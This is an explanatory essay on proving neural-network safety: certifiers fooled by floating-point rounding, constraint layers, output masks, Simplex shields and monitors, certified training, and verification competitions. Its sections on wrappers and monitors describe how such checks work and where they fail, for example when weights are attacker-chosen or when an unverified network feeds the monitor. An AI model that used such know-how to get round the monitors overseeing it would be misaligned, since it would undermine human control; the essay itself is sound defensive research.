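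The proof is about exact numbers, so rounding can break it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, tested an earlier program that calculates such certificates. When they gave it a network with extremely small weights, rounding made it calculate that L was 0, which would mean that no change could affect the output. They wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions and proved it correct. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, then found false certificates even from a program of this kind, because the network itself still rounds when it runs. Somebody who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's new method accounts for this rounding and loses relatively few certificates. The problem matters especially for architectural guarantees, since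 "every w" includes weights that an attacker has chosen.

### Outputs that always obey given constraints

A network can also end with a layer that moves its raw output to the nearest permitted one. *Pinet* (2025) does this when the set of permitted outputs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose a network divides a budget of 100 between two projects, where neither amount may be negative and the sum may not exceed 100. If the raw output is (90, 40), the sum is 30 too high, and the layer changes the output to (75, 25), the nearest permitted one.

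The layer cannot simply correct whichever limit the output breaks. The raw output (120, −10) is over budget by 10, and taking 5 from each amount gives (115, −15), which is still not permitted because the second amount is negative. In this example, *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates six candidates, one on each of the three boundary lines and one at each point where two lines meet. It discards the candidates that break a limit and returns the remaining candidate nearest the raw output, here (100, 0). This guarantees a permitted output whenever one exists. The boundary of the permitted region always has a part, such as a corner, on which every point is permitted, and one candidate lies there. The layer therefore always has a permitted candidate to return, and it returns only candidates that it has checked.

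Min and Azizan's *HardNet* (2024) used a single formula, which is faster but assumes that no constraint is a combination of the others. When that assumption fails, its output can violate the constraints. In a simulated test by Zhao and colleagues, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. CAffNet violated no constraints, while HardNet violated 2.6% of them, as many as an ordinary network that was only penalized for violations during training.

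For convex constraints, the layer does not make good answers harder to approximate. Suppose the right answer is permitted and the raw output is within 0.01 of it. Moving each of two points to its nearest permitted point never increases the distance between them. The right answer doesn't move because it is already permitted, so the corrected output is also within 0.01 of it. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) uses this idea to prove that such networks can approximate every continuous function that obeys the constraints.

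The practical drawbacks are larger. In the robot test, CAffNet took 1,563 milliseconds, compared with 43 for the ordinary network. It also scored about twice as badly on a measure of distance from the goal and effort, though the ordinary network drove into obstacles. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of limits, so twenty limits can require more than a million, although a lighter version of CAffNet needs fewer.

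When Zhao and colleagues added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. The guarantee was the same, since it never depended on training, but the network had not learned to work with the correction. They also caution that the guarantees don't ensure that the constraints are complete or the model of the robot is accurate.

### The output mask

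Melo and colleagues propose a more general version of the final layer, which works with any judge function that accepts or rejects outputs:

```
def masked(x):
    y = network(x)
    if judge(x, y):
        return y
    return fallback(x)   # an output the judge accepts
```

The proof has two cases. If the judge accepts y, the system returns y, and otherwise it returns an output that the judge is known to accept. The output is acceptable in both cases, whatever the network's architecture and weights. The proof requires only that the network, the judge and the fallback always finish, which a step limit can ensure.

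Apart from the difficulty of defining the judge, Melo and colleagues acknowledge that running it for every answer takes time and that the fallback may make the system less accurate. The method also requires the builder to know how to produce at least one acceptable output for every input. For a chatbot, this might be a polite refusal. A fallback is much harder to find for a program that controls an aircraft, because no single command is safe in every situation.

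Melo and colleagues add that the judge checks only one output at a time. If an agent runs the masked network in a loop, each step may be acceptable even if the sequence as a whole is not.

### Shields around learned controllers

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design that engineers originally developed for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. The design combines an untrusted controller that performs well, which can be a neural network, with a simple safe one that typically stops the system or carries out a few basic operations. A monitor switches to the safe controller when necessary.

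The monitor must switch to the safe controller early enough for it to succeed. Suppose a car drives towards a wall. Once a second, a neural network picks a speed in metres per second that differs from the last one by at most 1, and the car travels that many metres. If the car brakes as hard as possible from speed v, it travels v − 1 metres, then v − 2, and so on, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. Call a situation recoverable if the wall is at least this far away. The monitor accepts the network's speed if it leads to a recoverable situation, and otherwise brakes as hard as possible.

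A proof by induction shows that if the car starts in a recoverable situation, it never hits the wall. When the monitor accepts a speed, the next situation is recoverable because the monitor has checked it. When the monitor brakes, the distance to the wall and the distance the car still needs to stop both shrink by v − 1 metres. Each situation is therefore recoverable if the one before it was.

For example, a car 12 metres from the wall at a speed of 5 needs 10 metres to stop. If the network picks a speed of 6, the monitor rejects it and the car slows to 4. A monitor that checked only whether the car would hit the wall in the next second would accept 6, leaving 6 metres. Even with full braking, the car would then travel 5 metres in the following second and hit the wall in the second after that.

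Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards for its actions, call such a monitor a shield. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves safety by the same kind of induction and requires that the shield always leave at least one action permitted. The proof covers every behaviour of the environment within a specified range, so the shield in the example could allow for brakes that sometimes work less well. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) places a shield around an arbitrary learning algorithm and updates it from data, accepting a new version only if it passes a certification test. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic.

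The proof needs a verified condition for switching. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that some shields guarantee nothing because they identify safe situations using functions that have not been formally verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a practical complement to testing and verification where complete verification is still infeasible.

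### Does a proof about the wrapper answer the objection?

A defender of the construction reply can say that it still works when the system contains a trained network. People deploy the whole system, including its monitor and fallback, and the builders have a proof about that system, so they don't need one about the network. The mathematics is the same as for clipping, where f can be any program that always finishes. The blogger JM takes this view in *Provably Safe Systems*, discussing a proposal by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to surround AI with provable safeguards. JM writes, "Once we have proofs, we don't need intent," arguing that people wanted proofs because they couldn't trust an AI's intentions.

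A critic can reply that the impossibility arguments were about a capable AI, whereas the wrapper's proof would still hold if random numbers replaced the network's outputs. The proof therefore supports no claim about what the network contributes, such as skill or judgement.

I think the defender is right about any property that the wrapper can check and the fallback can secure, such as the car not hitting the wall. The critic is right about everything else, and even the wrapper's proof can depend on an unproved network. If the monitor relies on a second neural network to estimate the distance to the wall from camera images, the car is safe only as long as that estimate is accurate enough, because no monitor around the first network can make up for an error in the second.

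The network's contribution also depends on how often the wrapper overrules it. If the judge rejects nearly every output, the system is provably safe but does little more than the fallback, which the builders could have deployed without any training. The proof doesn't show how often the judge will reject outputs, so developers have to measure it.

### Transformer programs

Another approach is to restrict the class of programs until proof tools can handle its members one by one. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, do this for C-RASP, a small programming language that describes the kind of computation transformers can perform. Its programs read a text from left to right, count how often conditions have been true so far, and compare the counts. This simplified program checks whether brackets match:

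```
opens  = number of "(" so far
closes = number of ")" so far
broken = closes > opens
accept = broken has never been true, and opens == closes
```

For the text "())(", both counts end at 2, but the program rejects it because `broken` is true at the third symbol. Each count is a running total, equal to the previous total plus 0 or 1, so Jiang and colleagues translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. They then give them to Kind2, an existing tool that may prove a property for texts of every length, return a counterexample, or run out of time. It can run out of time because, even for C-RASP, no procedure can decide in every case whether a program accepts at least one text.

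They also built a tool that searches for such programs much as STOKE does, using Kind2 to validate them. Without Kind2, the tool's bracket-matching program was right on 99.5% of the held-out test texts.

The tests ran the tool together with Kind2 on 18 tasks, with a time limit of 300 seconds. Given a program that served as a complete specification, the tool found a provably equivalent one in 15 cases. Given examples and a partial specification, such as a program that accepts every permitted text but also some forbidden ones, it succeeded in 11.

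This applies the construction reply to programs that closely resemble transformers, but it doesn't involve gradient descent. Jiang and colleagues say that no practical method yet translates an ordinarily trained transformer into C-RASP, because the existing translations start from idealised ones. The tasks are also tiny compared with what language models do, and C-RASP can't express some simple ones, such as deciding whether a text contains an even number of a's. Other researchers conjecture that a C-RASP program exists for every task that transformers can learn on short texts and then perform correctly on longer ones. Even if they are right, somebody would still have to find each program.

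### What resists this treatment

No useful architecture can guarantee that a network is always right, because if every setting of the weights gave the correct answer to every input, training would be unnecessary. An architecture can guarantee only the part of a task that its designers already know how to state and enforce, and people use training for the rest.

Some constraints are easy to state but hard to enforce. If the permitted outputs are the solutions of a logical formula with 300 variables, a layer that always returns a permitted output has to solve the formula. Projection works well for convex sets because finding the nearest point in them is comparatively easy. The space around an obstacle isn't convex, so Zhao and colleagues replace it with a slightly smaller region that a single smooth function describes. *ENFORCE* (2025) names only two earlier methods that aim to enforce nonlinear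 constraints linking a network's input and output. According to Zhao and colleagues, one of them satisfies its constraints only in the limit, as its calculation continues.

The sensitivity of transformers is hard to limit. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no fixed limit on how fast such a product can change. For example, x · x changes about 20 times as fast as x near x = 10 and 2,000 times as fast near x = 1,000. Designers can replace the products with an operation that does have a limit, such as a comparison of distances, but that limit gets looser as texts get longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of other image classifiers.

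For language models, the larger problem is that few of the properties people care about concern single tokens (words or parts of words). A developer can set the probability of any token to zero at every step, and the model will never output that token, whatever its weights are. But it may still spell out the forbidden word letter by letter or describe the same thing in other words, and no list of forbidden tokens is equivalent to the rule "never help a forger".

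## Can networks be trained so that they are easy to prove things about?

If the architecture doesn't guarantee a property, a builder needs a proof about the particular weights that training produces. Two networks can give the same output on every input and still differ in how easy they are to verify, so the builder can train for weights that behave well and are also easy to prove things about.

### One function, with and without a proof

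Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

f(x) = a · ReLU(x) − b · ReLU(x)

The network should output 0 everywhere, and the specification is that f(x) never exceeds 0.5. Training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.6 and uses one example, x = 1, so the squared error is (a − b)². Each step of gradient descent lowers a and raises b by the same amount, so their sum stays at 1.6. With small steps, both weights converge to 0.8, where the two terms cancel and the network outputs 0 for every input.

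A simple verifier can check the specification with interval bounds, which are guaranteed lower and upper limits on each value in the network, calculated layer by layer. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the first term lies between 0 and 0.8 and the second between −0.8 and 0. The upper limits add up to 0.8, which is more than 0.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". But a total of 0.8 would require ReLU(x) to be 1 in the first term and 0 in the second, which is impossible.

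When a and b are positive, the interval upper limit is a. The weights a = b = 0.3 compute the same function as a = b = 0.8, and they pass the verifier. Ordinary training would have found the 0.3 weights if it had started at a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, but the error score is 0 for both pairs, so it does not favour 0.3 over 0.8.

Suppose we add 0.1 · a, a tenth of the verifier's upper limit, to the error score. The slope for a becomes 2(a − b) + 0.1, while the slope for b is still −2(a − b). With a step size of 0.1, the difference a − b soon settles at −0.025, and from then on both weights fall by 0.005 per step. After 58 steps, a drops just below 0.5 and the verifier approves the network. At that point b is about 0.52 and f(1) is about −0.025, so making the network provable has slightly reduced its accuracy.

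Part of this drawback is avoidable. If the penalty applies only to the part of the limit above 0.5, it disappears once a reaches 0.5. The squared error then pulls b down to 0.5 too, and the output returns to 0. But a will hover around 0.5, sometimes slightly above it, so penalising everything above 0.45 would work better.

The network with a = b = 0.8 already met the specification, and a better verifier would have proved this. If the verifier records that both terms contain the same quantity r = ReLU(x), it can calculate 0.8r − 0.8r = 0. Provability therefore depends on the verifier as well as the weights, and a builder can improve either.

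### Putting the verifier's bound into the error score

Certified training applies the same idea to networks with many weights. The form that takes the least computation, interval bound propagation, needs only two rules. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights, and the lower limit does the reverse. For a ReLU, the verifier applies the ReLU to both limits. The unit from the first section, with weights 2 and −4 and an added 1, returned 3 for the inputs 3 and 1. If each input may vary by 0.1 in either direction, its sum lies between 2 · 2.9 − 4 · 1.1 + 1 = 2.4 and 2 · 3.1 − 4 · 0.9 + 1 = 3.6. Calculating the limits takes only a small multiple of the time needed to run the network, and every step has a slope, so gradient descent can use them in training.

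Certified training calculates an image classifier's error from guaranteed bounds on its scores instead of the scores themselves. Suppose the network scores a photograph of a cat 2.1 for "cat" and 1.1 for "dog". The usual error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, here about 0.31. Now suppose interval bounds guarantee that, for all permitted changes to the photograph, the cat score is at least 1.2 and the dog score is at most 1.9. Using these two numbers gives an error of about 1.10. Once this error falls below 0.69, the guaranteed minimum cat score exceeds the guaranteed maximum dog score, so no permitted change can alter the answer.

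Training only on such bounds gives networks that are easy to verify but not very accurate, because it pushes weights down even when the network is already safe, as it did with a and b above. The main alternative, adversarial training, searches for the altered image that raises the error most, which is called an attack, and trains on the result. The resulting networks resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely prove it. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, explains that the true worst-case error lies between the error that an attack finds and the upper bound that a verifier guarantees. The best recent methods train on a mixture of both.

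One such method, CC-IBP, takes a weighted average of two margins, the one left after an attack and the one guaranteed by interval bounds. A margin is how far the right answer's score lies above another answer's. If the attack can only reduce the margin to 2 but interval bounds guarantee no more than −50, giving the bound 1% weight yields 0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 50 = 1.48. De Palma uses this 1% weight when each colour value in an image may change by 2 brightness steps out of 255, and 50% when it may change by 8. After training, a stronger verifier spends up to ten minutes on each image.

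### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Stronger verifiers usually keep straight lines in place of plain limits. Between x = −1 and x = 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 and never falls below the line s · x, for any slope s from 0 to 1. For the network with a = b = 0.8, this gives:

f(x) ≤ 0.8 · (x + 1)/2 − 0.8 · s · x

With s = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the upper limit is 0.4, which proves the specification. With s = 0 or s = 1, the limit is 0.8, no better than the interval bound.

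Verifiers can also split the range of inputs and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. For x between −1 and 0, both terms are 0. For x between 0 and 0.5, the interval upper limit is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4. For x between 0.5 and 1, the limit is 0.8 · 1 − 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4. So three parts are enough for even the simplest verifier to approve the network.

A bad choice of the slope s makes the bound looser but never wrong. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) relied on a similar property in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*. They trained two networks at once, one to classify images and one to choose the adjustable numbers in a bound on the classifier's worst violation. Any numbers the second network produces give a valid bound, so nobody has to trust that network, as with PrediPrune's model. They believed the verified accuracy figures they obtained for CIFAR-10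 were the first non-trivial ones.

De Palma reports that researchers found the loosest bounds, plain intervals, to work best for training, even though tighter bounds are closer to the error that matters, and attributes this to intervals being smoother and more continuous. A small example shows how a tight bound can mislead gradient descent. Let g(x) = x − ReLU(x + c), with x between −1 and 1 and c a weight close to 0. A common rule for choosing the line that bounds ReLU from below uses slope 1 if the range of x + c extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise.

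- With c = 0.01, the rule takes slope 1, and the upper limit is x − (x + 0.01) = −0.01, which is exact.
- With c = −0.01, it takes slope 0, and the upper limit is 1, although the true maximum is 0.01.

A tiny change in c moves the bound by about 1, yet at c = −0.01 the bound's gradient with respect to c is zero, so gradient descent cannot detect that a slightly larger c would help. The interval limit is 1 in both cases, so it is a worse bound but does not jump. Choosing the best slope every time would remove the jump here but would require more computation in every training step.

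In De Palma's collected results on CIFAR-10, training with interval bounds alone beats CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds. It yields proofs for 56.2% of test images against 54.0% for changes of 2 brightness steps, and 35.0% against 32.6% for changes of 8. On two datasets with more classes the order reverses, with interval bounds at 19.8% against 22.1% and 6.1% against 8.7%. These figures come from several papers with different set-ups, so the paradox that looser bounds can train better looks more like a difficulty with particular training methods than a law. De Palma also points to evidence that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and to attempts to make such training work by smoothing the error score.

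Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds on every box of inputs. So no task that calls for a continuous function is too complicated for interval proofs. But the theorem doesn't show that the network would be a practical size or that gradient descent would find it.

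The same researchers later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval bounds cannot prove. The limit is stricter for networks with a single layer of ReLU units. For any distance below 1, there is a set of points, each 2 apart from the next, that no such network can classify with an interval proof that its answers are stable within that distance.

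The theorem about three points does not contradict the approximation theorem. The approximation theorem applies when the specification is fixed first and a builder can look for a network that intervals can verify, whereas the theorem about three points says that once the network is fixed, there is a specification that intervals cannot verify. A builder who follows the construction reply starts from the specification and so is in the better position, at least if several layers are available.

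### How much accuracy a proof costs on images

Most work on certified training concerns robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, says robustness is the most-studied correctness property because it is generic. It covers only part of what people want from a classifier. Certified accuracy, which is reported for networks such as LipNeXt, counts only correct answers that come with a proof of robustness.

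De Palma's method adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network, to the mixture of attacks and interval bounds. The new network is trained to match the values just before the teacher's last layer while keeping its own bounds tight. All the networks have seven layers. The table gives their results, averaged over six runs for the certified networks and from a single run for each teacher. "Accuracy under attack" is the share of answers that stay correct under a strong standard attack.

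| Images | Permitted change to each value | Teacher's ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.2% | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.2% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 47.2% | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | 40.3% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |

These figures are not directly comparable with LipNeXt's, which are for a limit on the total distance an image may move, not on the change in each pixel value.

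Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by 3 to 23 percentage points compared with the teacher, but it makes the network easier to verify. With changes of 2 brightness steps, the verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for the network with certified training and 1.2% for the teacher, although the teacher has the same architecture and withstands attacks slightly better. The teacher may well be safe on most of the other images, but the verifier could not prove it within ten minutes per image.

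The gap between the last two columns is the share of images with neither a known attack nor a proof. On CIFAR-10, it is about 6% for small changes but only about 1% for changes of 8 steps. At 8 steps, almost all the lost accuracy comes from the network's actual behaviour, so better verifiers would add little.

Training methods have improved, but slowly. With the smallest changes on CIFAR-10, pure interval training reaches 68.1% ordinary accuracy and 56.2% certified accuracy, and De Palma's certified accuracy is more than eight points higher. On TinyImageNet, De Palma raised ordinary accuracy from 36.0% to 43.8% over the best earlier method, but raised certified accuracy by only 0.2 points. With changes of 8 steps on CIFAR-10, SortNet has the best certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison, 40.4%. SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz architecture of the kind described in the previous section, so designers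 can sometimes gain more by restricting the architecture than by training for provability.

De Palma chose the training settings using results on the same images used for evaluation, as other researchers in this field do. Each proof is still valid for its own image, but the percentages may be slightly too high for new images. Verification is also slow. It took roughly twelve days on one graphics processor for the downscaled ImageNet networks, compared with roughly four days of training.

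Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10. With changes of 0.008 (about 2/255), their verifier certified 58% of images for an adversarially trained network and none for one trained on interval bounds. They conclude that certified training works only on simple data. Their network is small and has an unusual recursive design, which may explain some of the difference, but the measurements are doubtful. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, certified accuracy for the interval-trained network rises from 18% for changes of 0.01 to 78% for changes of 0.08. A proof that covers large changes also covers small ones, so true certified accuracy cannot rise as the changes get larger. Each size of change was tested on a random choice of 512 images, but that would produce far less than a 60-point difference.

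### Controllers that come with a proof

A proof for one photograph covers only that photograph and others very similar to it. When a network controls a machine, engineers want a guarantee for every situation in a region, and this is where training and proof have been combined most closely.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, which acts like a measure of energy. V is 0 at the goal, such as a drone hovering in place, and positive everywhere else. If each step of the controlled system lowers V by at least a fixed percentage, the system must approach the goal. For example, suppose the state is a single number x, the controller chooses u = −x, and the next state is x + 0.1u = 0.9x. With V = x², each step multiplies V by 0.81, a 19% drop.

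Yang and colleagues get part of the proof from the architecture. They build V from a neural network in such a way that it is 0 at the goal and positive elsewhere for any weights, and they clip the controller's commands to what the motors can do. Whether V falls depends on the weights, so they have to verify it after training. For a box B of states and a threshold ρ, the verifier must show that for every state x in B:

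- V(x) is at least ρ, or
- the next state lies in B and its V is at most (1 − κ) · V(x), where κ is a small fixed number.

Only one step needs checking, because induction extends the result to all later steps, as it did for the car that never hit the wall. If V starts below ρ, it is lower after one step and the state is still in B, so the condition applies again. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about half a percent of its starting value within 50 steps. Every state in B where V is below ρ is a safe starting point, so builders want this region to be large.

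Yang and colleagues use counterexample-guided training, which searches for states that break the condition they want to prove, trains on them, and searches again. Unlike Souper's solver, this search uses a fast attack that can miss some counterexamples, so the proof has to come at the end, from the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. To their knowledge, they obtained the first formal guarantees for neural controllers that see only sensor readings and must estimate the rest of the state.

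Counterexample-guided training can produce a network that has the required property but is hard to verify. This can happen with the two-weight network. Its output never exceeds 0.5 on any input, even at the start of training, so the method has nothing to correct and can end at a = b = 0.8, where the interval verifier fails. In a larger example, α,β-CROWN needed 8.9 hours to verify a controller that Yang and colleagues had trained for a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that counterexample-guided training typically needs specially designed starting weights.

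Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trained on boxes that together cover all of B instead of on individual states. The error score includes the verifier's upper bound on the violation anywhere in each box. After every pass through the data, the method halves each box that it cannot yet verify, so most of the cuts are in difficult parts of B. It tries each direction and keeps the one that lowers the error most. The score also includes violations that an attack finds, a small safety margin, and a term that rewards a large safe region. Without this last term, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V at least ρ almost everywhere, and the proof would then cover almost no states.

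The results for the simulated drone compare this method with Yang and colleagues' controllers:

| What the controller sees | Verification time, counterexample-guided | Verification time, certified training | Size of the safe region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times as large |
| Sensor readings only | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times as large |

The speed-ups are 80-fold and 11-fold. In a 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the method, report that for the same kind of drone, certified training can yield a model that is five times faster to verify than a counterexample-trained one. They give neither running times nor a source, so the figures from Shi and colleagues, which include the times, are better evidence. All three figures show a speed-up. The increase in the region's size is less impressive than it sounds, because six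 numbers describe such a drone's full state, and a region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction.

These guarantees assume that the equations of motion are known exactly. A real drone in wind follows different equations, so the proof does not cover it unless the builders include a range of disturbances in the condition. Li and colleagues give a version of the condition that does this, and the same verifier can check it.

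### What happens to the proof when training continues

In all these methods, the developer works in a loop:

```
while True:
    network = train(network, regions)
    if verify(network) == "approved":
        return network          # deploy exactly these weights
    regions = split_hard_ones(regions)
```

The loop may never return a network, as with any procedure that ends with a sound verifier. If it does, the proof applies to the weights as they were when verified, because every limit in it was calculated from those weights. Shi and colleagues note that further training can introduce new violations in boxes the verifier has already approved, so their method has to recheck these boxes and sometimes split them again. They run the decisive verification only after training has ended.

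A training step that improves a network can also void a proof about it. Suppose the verifier has just approved the two-weight network at a = 0.5 and b = 0.525. One more training step on the squared error alone, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to 0.505 and 0.52, and f(1) moves from −0.025 to −0.015, closer to the target of 0. But the interval upper limit is now 0.505, so the verifier returns "unknown". A company that updates its network every month therefore needs to know how much of the old proof still applies after each update.

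The proof for this network used only two facts, that a is at most 0.5 and that b is not negative, so it also holds for any retrained version that meets both conditions. A developer can enforce them during retraining, for example by resetting a to 0.5 whenever a step takes it higher. For larger networks, the same approach requires a proof that covers a range for each weight. Such a proof usually gives looser bounds than one for fixed weights and, by Wurm's results, can be much harder to find.

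Another possibility is to reuse the part of a proof that covers unchanged layers. Researchers already reuse proofs between questions about the same network. The verifier first finds a template, which is a box of values at some middle layer from which the remaining layers can only lead to the right answer. For a new question, it calculates the range of possible values only as far as that layer. If this range fits inside the template, the proof is complete. By the same logic, a template stays valid after retraining if only the layers before it have changed, since the proof for the later layers does not depend on the earlier weights. If only the later layers have changed, the verifier can keep the limits for the earlier layers and recalculate the rest.

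Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied how much work templates save, without retraining the network, when a verifier has many questions about it. Suppose a network has seven layers that take equal time to verify, and the template sits after the second. If 90% of the questions match the template, the verifier saves 0.9 · 5/7, or about 64%, of its work and runs up to 2.8 times as fast. If only 30% match, it saves about 21%, and it can be slower than before if creating and comparing templates takes more work than that.

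The share of questions a template matches depends on the units whose input range crosses zero, because the ReLU may or may not pass those inputs on. A template has to allow for every such unit in every question it covers. If the questions differ in which units are uncertain, a template wide enough to match most of them is often too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues wrote a program that predicts whether templates will help and leaves them out if not. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier way of using templates. If reuse saves so little when the weights stay the same, a developer should not expect much from it after retraining changes all of them.

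The method of Shi and colleagues also lets the verifier start from the boxes that training created, so it doesn't have to find again which parts of B need fine cuts. These boxes contain no claims about the weights, and the verifier calculates every bound afresh, so outdated boxes can slow verification but can't produce a false approval. A developer could start verifying this month's controller from last month's boxes, which would probably help if the two controllers are similar.

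None of this requires predicting what an update will do, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem on self-modification does not rule it out. The practical limit is verification time, which is less than an hour for the drone.

### How far this counts as construction

A certified controller meets the construction reply's condition that builders choose a system together with its proof. Its builders deploy it only if the verifier approves it. The property covers every state in a region, and the proof influenced the choice of weights throughout training. In this last respect, certified training is closer to Dijkstra's practice than STOKE, which used its validator only on candidates that had already passed the tests.

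Dijkstra's derivation ensured that the resulting program was correct, while certified training makes a proof more likely and then checks whether there is one. Builders therefore can't promise in advance that they will have a provable system, but they can promise not to deploy one without a proof. That is enough to support the reply if the aim is safety, though it is less satisfactory if competitors deploy systems without waiting for proofs.

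Certified image classifiers meet the condition only in part. Their builders have proofs for 64% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and those proofs don't cover the photographs users will send. A verifier can check each new photograph when it arrives, and the system can refuse to answer if the proof fails, as in Melo and colleagues' output mask. But such a check, like LipNeXt's certificates, can show only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

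The method that works for controllers also doesn't extend easily to images or text, because it covers the whole region with boxes. Cutting each input range in half once gives 64 boxes for a state of six numbers, but 2^3072 boxes for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers. Training can shape the weights so that each box needs fewer cuts, but it can't reduce the number of inputs. With thousands of inputs, builders have to limit their proofs to small neighbourhoods or find a property that doesn't require covering the whole space.

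## Can an ordinarily trained network be proved safe afterwards?

Any proof about the weights of an ordinarily trained network has to come from verification after training. Critics of the construction reply expect such verification to fail, but defenders can point to tools that already succeed at it. How well the tools work depends less on the number of weights than on the question asked and how many of the network's units that question leaves undecided.

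### How a complete verifier works

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1:

output = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y)

The specification is that the output stays below 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the specification holds, but the verifier has to prove it. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, and on that range ReLU(z) is at most (z + 2)/2. Adding the two upper bounds gives x + 2, so the output is at most 3. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 2.5.

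The verifier then picks a unit and treats its two states as separate cases:

- If the first unit returns 0, the output is at most (x − y + 2)/2, which never exceeds 2. This case is proved.
- If the first unit passes its sum on, the output is at most (x + y) + (x − y + 2)/2, which reaches 3 at x = y = 1. This is still too loose, so the verifier splits the second unit as well. If that unit passes its sum on, the output is 2x, and if it returns 0, the output is x + y. Neither exceeds 2.

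The cases cover every input, so the specification holds. If the limit had been 1.5, the search would have reached the case where the output is 2x, tried x = 1 and y = 0, and returned that input as a counterexample. In outline, the procedure is:

```
todo = [no assumptions]
while todo:
    case = todo.pop()
    if upper_bound(case) < limit:
        continue                    # this case is proved
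    if find_violation(case):
        return "unsafe"
    unit = pick_undecided_unit(case)
    todo.append(case + "unit passes its sum on")
    todo.append(case + "unit returns 0")
return "safe"
```

The search always ends because every split fixes one more unit. Once all units are fixed, the network is linear, so the verifier can calculate the exact maximum and either prove the case or find a violation. Given enough time, the verifier is therefore sound and complete.

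The verifier only has to split "unstable" units, whose sums can be either positive or negative for the inputs in question. If x ranged from 3 to 4 in the example, both sums would always be positive and a single pass would give the exact answer. Twenty unstable units allow about a million combinations of states, and 300 allow about 2 × 10^90.

Good bounds let the verifier prove many combinations at once, as they did above when the first unit returned 0. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, report search trees of 163 to 2,535 cases for five small image classifiers. They also noticed that each split nearly always improves the bound. Their tool therefore splits several units at once, then checks whether fewer would have been enough, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

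### What the verification competition measured

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next one, with thirteen tools and 30 benchmarks. Each question consists of a network, an exact specification and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect answer.

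α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues used for their controllers, won in both years. On the 24 main benchmarks of 2026, it answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions correctly, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one incorrect answer and none to the other 208. The table shows its results on six of these benchmarks.

| Networks | Training | Weights per network | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
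|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | ordinary | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | adversarial | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers | ordinary and two certified methods | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | certified | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | adversarial, one also certified | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
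| VGG16 image classifier | ordinary | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

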